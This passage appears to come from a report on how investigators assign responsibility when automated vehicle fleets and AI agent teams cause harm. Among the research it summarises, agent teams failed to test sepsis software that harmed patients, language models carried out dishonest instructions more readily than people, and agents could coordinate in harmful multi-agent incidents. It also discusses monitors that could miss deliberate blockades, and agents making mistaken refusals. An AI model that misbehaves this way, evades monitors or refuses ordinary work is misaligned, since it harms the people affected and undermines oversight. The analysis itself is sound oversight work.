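Statistics also have a different role when one system directs every vehicle. In the airline cases, judges could see that pilots were acting together but needed proof that the union was behind it. With a fleet, the source of the pattern is much less in doubt, unless an outsider has interfered, as in Moscow. The investigator still has to find out why the pattern occurred, and the best evidence is the optimizer's settings, the instructions people gave about them, and the history of changes.

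The table lists signs worth checking, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | Records to request | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The change came from outside the team that normally manages the setting | Who requested and approved it, and their messages at the time | A safety officer or lawyer had a reason to intervene |
| Nobody analysed the change beforehand | Forecasts and tests dated before it | An emergency left no time |
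| The operator skipped its usual notice | Notices of similar changes | It rarely gives notice to anyone |
| Nobody looked at the results | Reports and data requests after the change | Automatic monitoring covered it |
| The setting stayed in place despite warnings of harm | Complaints, replies and internal alerts | The warnings did not reach anyone who could act |
| Service recovered when the other side gave in | Dates of the reversal and of any negotiations | The concession removed a real cost |

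An investigator should be wary of treating these signs as independent evidence. Suppose there is a 1% probability that a change was coercive. Three independent signs, each three times as likely in a coercive case as in an innocent one, would raise that probability to about 21%. But someone in a hurry might skip the analysis, the notice and the review of results all at once. If haste would explain all three, they are worth little more than one sign, which raises the probability only to about 3%. A message that states a purpose is valuable partly because haste doesn't explain it.

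The last row of the table is the closest equivalent to the end of United's 2000 dispute, but a fleet's operator may have a better excuse. Suppose a council imposes a $2 fee on each trip, service to the district falls by 60%, and it recovers when the council repeals the fee. The fee makes trips less profitable, so an optimizer that isn't being used to pressure the council might also cut service and then restore it. The investigator can replay requests from before the fee with $2 added to the cost of each trip. If service falls by only 10% in the replay, the added cost explains about a sixth of the actual fall, and the operator needs another reason for the rest. The investigator would also have to allow for passengers who stopped travelling because the fee made trips more expensive.

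The objective function can provide evidence for or against a coercive purpose. Punishing a council does not help an optimizer maximize fares minus costs, because that calculation does not depend on whether the council backs down. But if the operator has added a reward for favorable decisions by officials, or trained the system on results that include them, the software could learn to apply pressure without being specifically instructed to. The investigator should then ask who chose that reward and whether they foresaw the result. If a language model helps manage the fleet, its written instructions are settings too, and the operator should keep every version.

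A clean change history does not rule out a coercive purpose. Managers may discover that an old setting is hurting a district and keep it because the harm has become useful. The history would not show that decision, because it records only changes. The investigator would need to look at what managers knew and when, and whether they rejected a proposal to fix the problem. If they offered to restore service in return for a concession, the offer would be strong evidence of purpose even though nobody had changed the optimizer.

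Separate software agents can coordinate without anyone telling them to. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts that after an incident in July 2026, OpenAI used its agents' recorded reasoning as evidence of how they had behaved as a group. Investigators therefore need accurately timestamped transcripts from all the agents involved, not only the one that did the visible damage.

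Similar behavior does not prove that agents communicated, because agents built on the same model may respond identically to the same situation. Anderson distinguishes misbehavior that spreads from one agent to another from misbehavior that a shared environment triggers in many agents at once. In the first case, an agent's conduct should change only after it receives a message from another agent or sees what others did. In the second, the conduct of agents with no contact should also change, at about the time they encounter the same trigger.

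An investigator who can rerun the agents in isolation from real systems can test whether communication explains their collective behavior by giving them the same tasks with and without access to one another's messages. If they all book up the same clinic's appointments in both conditions, communication is not needed to explain it. If they do so only when they can exchange messages, the transcripts should show which message came first and how the other agents responded. Recorded reasoning can be incomplete, so an investigator should give more weight to an explanation that also matches what the agents did. Even a complete record of the agents' coordination does not establish whether any person wanted it. The evidence for that is the instructions people gave the agents and what those people did after learning of the result.

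## Dividing responsibility among operator, designer, client and agents

Suppose ten driverless cars block a junction when six would have been enough. If any one car had stayed away, the other nine would still have blocked it. So no single car is a but-for cause of the blockade (something without which it would not have happened), even though the ten together caused it.

An operator sent those cars, a designer wrote the software that chose them, and a client may have asked for the result. Researchers have developed formulas for dividing responsibility in such cases. An investigator can use them to test the excuse that one car or one person made no difference, but should know what the formulas leave out before quoting a number in court.

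### Two ways to measure a contribution

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure a cause's responsibility for an outcome by the smallest number of other changes, N, needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins 11–0, each vote would have been decisive only if five others had gone the other way, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every winning vote is decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

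At the junction, four other cars would have to leave before any of the remaining six became necessary, so each car's degree is 1/5.

The dispatcher that sent all ten cars, which may be a person or an optimizer, is a but-for cause with a degree of 1, because no car would have come without its instruction. The degrees of the cars and the dispatcher add up to 3. The total can exceed 1 because the measure describes how close each one came to being decisive and does not divide a fixed total. An investigator should therefore not present a car's degree of 1/5 as 20% of the blame.

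The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation, divides a fixed total among participants. To divide responsibility for a harm, the method treats participants as joining one at a time in random order, and the one whose arrival completes the harm is assigned all of it. A participant's Shapley value is the average harm assigned to it over all possible orders.

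The blockade is complete once the dispatcher and at least six cars have joined. The dispatcher completes it if six to ten cars joined earlier. The number of cars that join before the dispatcher is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten, so this happens in 5 cases out of 11. The dispatcher's value is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, and the ten cars share the remaining 6/11, about 0.05 each.

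The two measures can also rank participants differently. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) has an example with three players, in which the third can bring about the result with either of the others. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, even though the third belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the third and 1/6 for each of the others.

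### Why obedient cars distort the result

The dispatcher's value of 5/11 assumes that most of the cars could ignore its instruction. In six of the 11 cases, the dispatcher joins before there are enough cars to block the junction, so the calculation treats the junction as still open. But driverless cars do not decide whether to obey. If all ten always go where the dispatcher sends them, its instruction is enough to cause the blockade, so its value should be 1 and theirs should be 0.

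The assumption has perverse consequences. If the dispatcher sends only six cars, every car is necessary and the dispatcher's value falls to 1/7, the same as each car's. If it sends 100, its value rises to 95/101. An operator could apparently reduce its responsibility by sending only as many cars as it needs to block the junction.

Chockler and Halpern partly anticipated this problem by letting the analyst exclude unreasonable hypothetical situations. If the analyst excludes those in which cars disobey, the dispatcher's degree of responsibility is 1 and every car's is 0.

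In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) find that standard definitions of causality do not fully account for how one agent's actions depend on what others did earlier. In simulations of a card game, correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the method. They also argue that agents should not be able to lower their responsibility by increasing the number of their actions that would have to change. If an analyst treats each dispatch as a separate act, sending 100 cars instead of ten reduces the degree of responsibility for each dispatch from 1/5 to 1/95. An investigator should therefore treat a coordinated set of dispatches as one decision.

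The calculation is more reasonable for human drivers, who can often turn down a job. Before using either formula, the investigator should find out which participants could really have refused, for example by checking records of how often drivers decline similar requests.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, propose a measure of causal responsibility designed for traffic. It compares the number of moves open to a road user with the number that would have been open if a group had behaved as expected. Suppose ten cars block a junction, leaving an ambulance with no possible moves, when it would have had eight if the junction were clear. The group's score is (8 − 0)/8, or 1, but each car's individual score is 0 because removing that car alone would free no moves.

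An agent's score depends on what behavior was expected of it. In their simulations, George and colleagues assume that every agent was expected to stay still. By that standard, a car standing in a junction would score zero, so someone investigating a blockade should instead compare the stopped car with one that drove on.

### What each party knew and could have changed

None of these measures depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility someone should have expected before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, none of whom knows which one has the live bullet. Only the marksman with that bullet is responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what people should have known, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking its well-documented side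 effects.

This distinction helps separate a client, an operator and a designer. In a hypothetical case, a retailer in a dispute with a district's council asks its delivery company to make the district "less of a priority". A manager at the delivery company lowers the district's weight to 0.7, using a setting in software bought from an outside designer, and deliveries there slow. They would not have slowed if any one of the request, the change or the setting had been missing. All three parties are therefore but-for causes with a degree of 1, and the Shapley value assigns each of them a third.

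The designer and the manager may know very different things. If the designer sells the same setting to many companies and had reason to expect a 1% chance of this kind of harm, its degree of blame is 0.01. If the manager knew about the dispute and was almost certain that deliveries would slow, the manager's degree of blame is close to 1. The designer is more to blame if residents complain to it and it helps the delivery company keep the setting.

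| Party | What it controls | Evidence of what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The result it pays for, and requests about particular places or people | Contracts, messages and payment terms |
| Operator | The objective function, its weights and the response to complaints | The change history, service figures by district and internal alerts |
| Designer | The available settings, defaults, warnings and checks | Test results, manuals and support requests |
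| Agents | Whatever their programming and instructions leave open | The inputs they received, their transcripts and any refusals |

Blame also depends on how hard the harm was to avoid. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen at a lake where the fish will die out if ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so and joins in. Each fisherman's degree of blame is near zero, because the fish would have died anyway, but the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern base the group's blame on how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. The group deserves little blame if they had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit.

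Their formula multiplies the reduction in the probability of harm by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of coordinating and N sets how heavily costs count. Suppose a different setting would have cut the chance of a blockade from 90% to 10%, and N is $100,000. If the change would have cost $5,000, the degree of blame is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. At $90,000, it is 0.08. An operator whose optimizer already coordinates every car can seldom claim, as the fishermen could, that coordinating would have cost too much.

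Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score deliberately excludes intentions, so a high score is not evidence of coercion, which depends on why someone acted. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a framework with nine factors, including a person's role, intent and autonomy as well as causation and foreseeability. It also notes the criticism that the Shapley value may assign the most blame to whoever contributes most to a shared task.

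### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many officials contribute to a decision. He argued for examining what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming the person in charge or the whole group as a general solution, because the person in charge may have done little and individuals can hide in a group.

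Software adds more contributors. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that an agent that delegates work has authority but can see little of the other agents' reasoning, while the agents doing the work control it but lack the wider context. The problem then extends to the people who designed and run the agents.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and operator may be unable to do either, and Matthias concluded that holding them responsible would then be unfair.

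In practice, someone often gets the blame anyway. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest the system protects the technology and its owner at that person's expense.

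A March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But federal investigators also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately and supervised its safety drivers poorly.

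In a fleet, the nearest human may be a remote worker. During San Francisco's blackout, stopped Waymo cars waited for remote confirmation. Investigators who ask why one worker took several minutes to answer might never ask who decided how many workers to employ or how often the cars would request help.

The main reply to Matthias is that people can be answerable for a system without being able to predict everything it does. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people choose how to design machines and whom to hold accountable for them. An operator can foresee that some cars will be stranded if it has too few remote workers, without predicting which car will stop at which junction. It can also choose what to train a dispatch model on and compare waits across districts, even if it cannot explain the model's individual decisions.

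For a centrally run fleet, the reply is usually stronger than the argument for a responsibility gap. Matthias's argument has some force the first time a system does something that reasonable testing would not have revealed, but much less once residents have complained or the operator's own figures show the harm.

### Vague goals

Setting a goal for a machine may make it easier to avoid thinking about how it will achieve that goal. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying.

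About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit reporting rules, about 75% were honest. When they chose examples for it to learn from, about half were. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

People who turned the dial toward profit did not have to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, an executive who would not write "delay pickups until the council gives in" might approve rewarding the software for favorable decisions by officials and leave it to find a way to get them.

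The participants played for small sums in an experiment with no identifiable victim, so the percentages do not predict how executives will behave. But an investigator should not treat the absence of an explicit order as strong evidence of innocence. The investigator should ask what the person expected the goal to produce, why they did not state it more precisely, and what they did when they saw the results.

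### Responsibility within a team of agents

AI agents may also leave a problem for others to solve. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Aligning AI Teams* why teams of agents can behave less safely than single agents built on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

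The goals were incompatible. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much of one goal to sacrifice for the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. When all the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the software was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but no more than about 5 for the two least capable. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of single agents or from the same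 team's performance on another task.

To explain the gap, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis software, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across the five models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage on this task. They explained the gap less well on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model. The model that read the sepsis transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations.

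Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review one another's work, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a document setting out the safety requirements with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this combination than with the ordinary team, compared with 26 points higher with the lead alone and 15 with the document alone.

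All the agents in these experiments were Claude models working on artificial tasks, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The results still suggest that it is useful for an investigator to ask which person or agent was responsible for checking the combined effect, and whether they could change it. If nobody was, the fault lies mainly with whoever divided up the work. Agents are trained to stay within their instructions for good reason, since one that rewrote others' work uninvited could also do damage.

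### Finding the agent that caused a failure

An investigator dealing with hundreds of agents may want software to search the transcripts for the one responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. Later work has improved on its results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records that included what each agent had received as well as what it produced. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors spread from step to step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checked whether each agent had correctly used the information it received.

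| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built systems | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, average of five test sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The tests did not all use the same cases, so the table is not a ranking. Guo and colleagues' accuracy in identifying the right step ranged from 31% on one set of natural failures to 81% on a set in which researchers had inserted the errors. An investigation of a real fleet would probably be more like the harder cases. A tool that names the wrong agent about a third of the time can suggest where to look first, but its answer is not good evidence against anyone.

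Better records make failures much easier to attribute. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that at least 21% of the 184 failures in the 2025 collection could not be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. In their own tests, leaving out the agents' inputs and the system description cut accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30% to 17%.

Most of the tools also use a but-for test, which may not suit a collective harm. They look for the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If ten cars are at a junction and six are enough to cause the harm, correcting any one car's action would not prevent it, so no car meets the test. A tool could still identify the dispatcher's instruction, but only if the record includes it.

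Two investigators reading the same transcript can blame different agents if they define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent makes a mistake and a second agent, whose job is to check, misses it. One definition blames the first agent, because correcting its mistake would have prevented the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the mistake. Both facts are worth reporting.

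Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript alone. They recommend replaying the run from a saved point with only the suspected cause changed. In one experiment, however, five restored copies of a system always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the system's place in a sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An investigator should therefore check a replay against the original log, because replays that agree with one another may simply share the same fault.

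### The power to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has long been difficult because a leader needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them can refuse. AI systems that replace those people could remove this obstacle. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic responds to the same concern by asking Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic.

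Thompson was concerned that blame is hard to assign when many hands are involved, but this also gives more people the chance to refuse. When one optimizer controls a fleet, it is easier to find out who was responsible for a blockade, but fewer people could have prevented it. A taxi driver might refuse to park across a junction, whereas a driverless car will park there if its software permits it.

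Köbis and colleagues provide some experimental support for this argument. Language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions written by participants. Forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently.

Human refusal is not a dependable safeguard either. In Fort Lee, bridge staff kept the lanes closed until an executive found out. Like the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the executive could see the whole effect and had the authority to change it.

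Many fleets also have no software that could refuse an instruction. A solver multiplies a district's minutes by 0.7 whatever the reason for the number. Only the engineers who set the weight could object, and there may be only one or two of them. Software can refuse when language-model agents interpret instructions or manage the settings, but whether it does depends partly on how the agents' designer trained them.

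Even a capable agent may see no reason to refuse its part in a blockade. If ten agents each control one car, each may receive an ordinary request to wait near a junction. At least five would have to refuse for the blockade to fail. If each independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the blockade would fail only about 0.2% of the time. With a 50% chance each, it would fail about 62% of the time, but agents that refused half of their ordinary-looking requests would be useless.

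An agent that assigns all ten cars, or a monitor that reads every agent's messages, is in a much better position to notice that the cars are converging on one place. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to follow a team's record as it unfolds and decide at each step whether to let the work continue or raise an alarm. However, the model looks for errors that will make the task fail, so it could miss a deliberate blockade, where the task may be going exactly as planned.

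Mistaken refusals could be common because real coercion is presumably rare. Suppose one dispatch in 100,000 belongs to a coercive blockade. An agent that refuses 90% of coercive dispatches and 1% of ordinary ones would make about 1,100 mistaken refusals for every correct one. Some of these mistakes could be serious. For example, an agent might refuse to send cars to evacuate a neighbourhood before a wildfire because they would converge on a few streets, as they would in a blockade.

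Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. If a whole fleet wrongly refused and stopped in traffic, it would cause the kind of obstruction that refusal was meant to prevent. Anthropic's constitution gives such correlated mistakes, along with limited information and the risk of deception, as reasons for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment. The constitution generally favors raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action.

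Asking a question first can cause much less delay than refusing. Suppose preventing a blockade would save 3,000 vehicle-minutes of delay, and a mistaken refusal would delay a passenger by 30 minutes. If the agent's refusal would be enough to prevent the blockade, refusing reduces the expected delay only when the probability of a blockade is above about 1%. If asking a supervisor takes one minute, and the supervisor would stop a real blockade, asking reduces the expected delay at any probability above about 1 in 3,000. But a supervisor who ordered the blockade will give a reassuring answer, so the agent needs a way to reach someone who does not report to that supervisor.

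## Choosing remedies and standing controls

Drivers and software agents will not reliably refuse to take part in a coercive scheme, so cities and states also need rules for the operator.

The right remedy depends partly on what the investigation found. After an accident, the operator should repair the fault and show that the repair works. If the harm was an accepted side effect, a regulator can limit it or make the operator compensate the people affected. Deliberate coercion justifies penalties for the people who chose it, although fraud law may not reach them, as the Fort Lee prosecutions showed. Motive is often the hardest thing to prove, but a rule that limits how long a fleet may block a street, or how far a district's service may fall, can be enforced without proving it.

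### Rules for vehicles and rules for fleets

Most traffic law applies to one vehicle at a time. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and was fined $957,008. The fines averaged about $115 a ticket, or $1,700 a day for the whole fleet. Tickets rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, although the fleet may have grown too.

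An optimizer can treat such a fine as a cost. Suppose a car can wait in an illegal space, with a 5% chance of a $115 ticket, or drive to a legal one, which costs $8 in energy and lost time. The expected fine is $5.75, so an optimizer that minimizes costs will choose the illegal space every time.

Flat fines also don't match the harm. On the busy two-lane road described earlier, one 20-minute stop causes ten times as much delay as ten two-minute stops, but with a flat fine per stop, the ten short stops would cost the operator ten times as much. A charge based on vehicle-hours of delay would fix this if someone could measure the delay.

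Rules for single vehicles still catch dangerous driving, and a well-chosen one can sometimes prevent a fleet-level effect. The table applies both kinds of rule to harms from earlier cases.

| Harm | Rule for each vehicle or decision | Rule for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One illegal U-turn | A citation records it | Adds little unless the error recurs |
| Waymo's stoppages in the San Francisco blackout | Little help, because police could not yet cite driverless cars for moving violations | A test with hundreds of simultaneous requests could have exposed the backlog beforehand |
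| Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan | A duty to leave traffic safely without a connection might have prevented much of it | A regulator could restrict the fleet until the company explained the cause |
| False taxi orders in Moscow | No help, because each order looked ordinary | An alarm when many cars head for one place |
| Slower Prime deliveries in two Washington ZIP codes | No help, because each choice of carrier could pass an audit | A limit on how far a district's service may fall |
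| New York's driver lockouts | A driver could contest one lockout | Advance notice and guaranteed hours of access |

California's police could not cite driverless cars for moving violations until July 2026, but acting on one car at a time would have been impractical during the blackout anyway. If all 1,593 of Waymo's stops had been illegal and each citation had taken five minutes, the citations would have required about 133 hours of police time.

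### California's 2026 regulations

On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new driverless-vehicle rules that combine both kinds. Several of the main duties began on July 1.

In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which for a robotaxi is the company that holds the permit. Under the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

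The notice carries no set fine. According to a department spokesman in the Los Angeles Times report *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV reviews each incident and may restrict or suspend a permit if violations continue. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), self-driving car safety expert Phil Koopman says that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what the record leads to.

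Each notice gives a time, a place and a license plate, so an analyst can look for patterns across notices. But the number of notices also depends on where the police are. A district with twice as many officers may produce twice as many notices for the same driving.

The emergency duties in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* require remote staff who can tell what the vehicle is doing to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. If that standard had applied during the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers would have waited no more than 16 minutes in total for Waymo to answer their 31 calls.

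Emergency officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless vehicles, a practice known as geofencing. According to California DMV's summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. The regulation gives the company two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but Article 3.8 sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The department says in its statement of reasons that it reworded the definition of the closed area to match state law after commenters objected that the draft went beyond it.

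An auditor should therefore record when the company received the message, when it instructed the cars and when the last one left. A car that has run out of charge or is waiting for remote help may be unable to leave, so the power probably works better for keeping cars out of an area than for clearing them from it.

Companies must also report immobilized vehicles every quarter. Robotaxi companies apparently have to give the time and location of each case, since the rule exempts only privately owned vehicles in non-commercial use from that requirement. These reports could fill some of the gaps left by Waymo's confidentiality claims, but only if the department publishes them or shares them with cities.

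The DMV's power to request information may be the most useful provision for an investigator. A credible report from the public, which could be a resident's video of one stranded car, is enough to start an inquiry. The department can then demand a list of all similar incidents across the fleet, with their times, places and software versions.

Finally, the department can reduce a company's daily fleet, its area or its hours. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can do so immediately. The company can then request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

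### What has happened since July 1

The first serious test of the new duties came three days after they began, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the July 4 fireworks and Waymo cars contributed to gridlock. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. A photograph in KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* shows some of them.

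According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that state rules did not adequately cover major incidents. He also cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

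If the reports about the overrides are right, the events of July 4 are evidence that this safeguard failed seriously. They are weaker evidence about geofencing, because the city may not yet have had a working link. A company has 30 business days to give an official the necessary information, so an official who applied on July 1 might have had to wait until mid-August.

Other officials soon proposed further measures. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that on July 8 the head of the federal road-safety agency gave companies until the end of the month to explain how they would keep their cars from obstructing emergency crews. It was unclear how the agency would punish the companies. A San Francisco supervisor proposed fines for such obstruction, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency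 response* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a bill that would set national standards.

In October the city tried restricting robotaxis in advance, keeping Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of the Presidio and much of the waterfront during Fleet Week, an annual naval celebration. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reproduced the city's map of the closed area several days before the event. The city also expanded public transit and discouraged driving, so a weekend without gridlock would not show how much the restriction helped.

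The DMV's clearest use of its power over a whole fleet was its November ban on Waymo cars on freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and that the department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Earlier corrections had not stopped cars from entering construction zones. The ban applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

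The ban has no end date and stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo responded by suspending freeway trips in every market, and that this was the second halt to its California freeway service in 2026.

A regulator can therefore restrict an entire fleet quickly once it sees a pattern. It is much less clear whether the emergency duties work on an ordinary day, because no one appears to have published figures for notices, answer times or geofencing messages.

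### Safe behavior without a connection

A clearing order is useless if the cars can't receive it. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days after the Wuhan stoppage, attributes it to the cars losing their connection to the company's cloud platform, after which each car followed its risk-minimizing procedure and stopped where it was. The article names no source for this explanation, so an investigator should still ask for the cars' logs. It also reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours and could not get effective help through the emergency button or the car's phone.

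Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that has lost its connection, but 100 cars stopping at once can block a ring road.

A draft Chinese standard would require the driving system to use its own equipment, instead of relying on remote staff, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The standard would be mandatory, but according to 凤凰网 it was still awaiting approval when the draft was completed on June 16, 2026. An investigator should check whether the government has since issued it and whether it applies to cars already on the road.

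The rule's drawbacks are that a car needs enough computing power and reliable enough sensors to reach a safe place on its own, and that it might make a mistake a remote worker would have prevented. A regulator could test compliance by disconnecting a group of cars on a closed course and measuring how many leave the traffic lanes and how long they take.

### Europe's duties on automated decisions

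The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and give notice before making changes that affect their working conditions. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand an explanation and request a review, and the platform must respond to that request within two weeks.

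The directive also forbids platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, including the right to join a union. This rule would be relevant if an operator identified likely strikers and gave them less work.

Requiring a human decision could make mass lockouts expensive. If a platform locked out 10,000 drivers a day and someone spent one minute on each case, the reviews would take about 21 eight-hour shifts each day. But staff might simply approve whatever the software proposed. A court might also have to decide whether an hour without access counts as a restriction of the account.

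The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives, how their automated decisions affect workers. These evaluations may be more useful to an investigator looking for patterns across many decisions. However, two years is a long time for a driver who is losing income, and the directive does not protect residents of a district where people wait too long for a car.

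Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. States often miss such deadlines, so an investigator has to check the law of the country concerned. Until a state acts, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

### Further controls and their costs

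A regulator could require an operator to send a daily copy of its logs to an independent custodian. A digital fingerprint can reveal that someone altered a file, but only a copy protects against deletion. In the earlier example, the optimizer's inputs totaled about 700 entries every ten seconds, or 6 million a day. At 100 bytes each, that is about 600 megabytes, which is cheap to store. A bigger drawback is the risk to privacy, since the custodian would hold a second record of everyone's journeys. The operator could encrypt the copy so that opening it required any two of three keys, held by the operator, the regulator and a court.

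If operators had to give notice before changing the objective function, others could record a baseline first, much as New York's 72-hour rule warns drivers before a lockout. But an operator that retrains its models every night might send a notice every day, and people would soon stop reading them. A better rule would be to replay last week's requests with the new settings and require notice only if the average wait in any district rises by more than, say, 10%. Urgent safety repairs would need an exemption, with a report afterwards.

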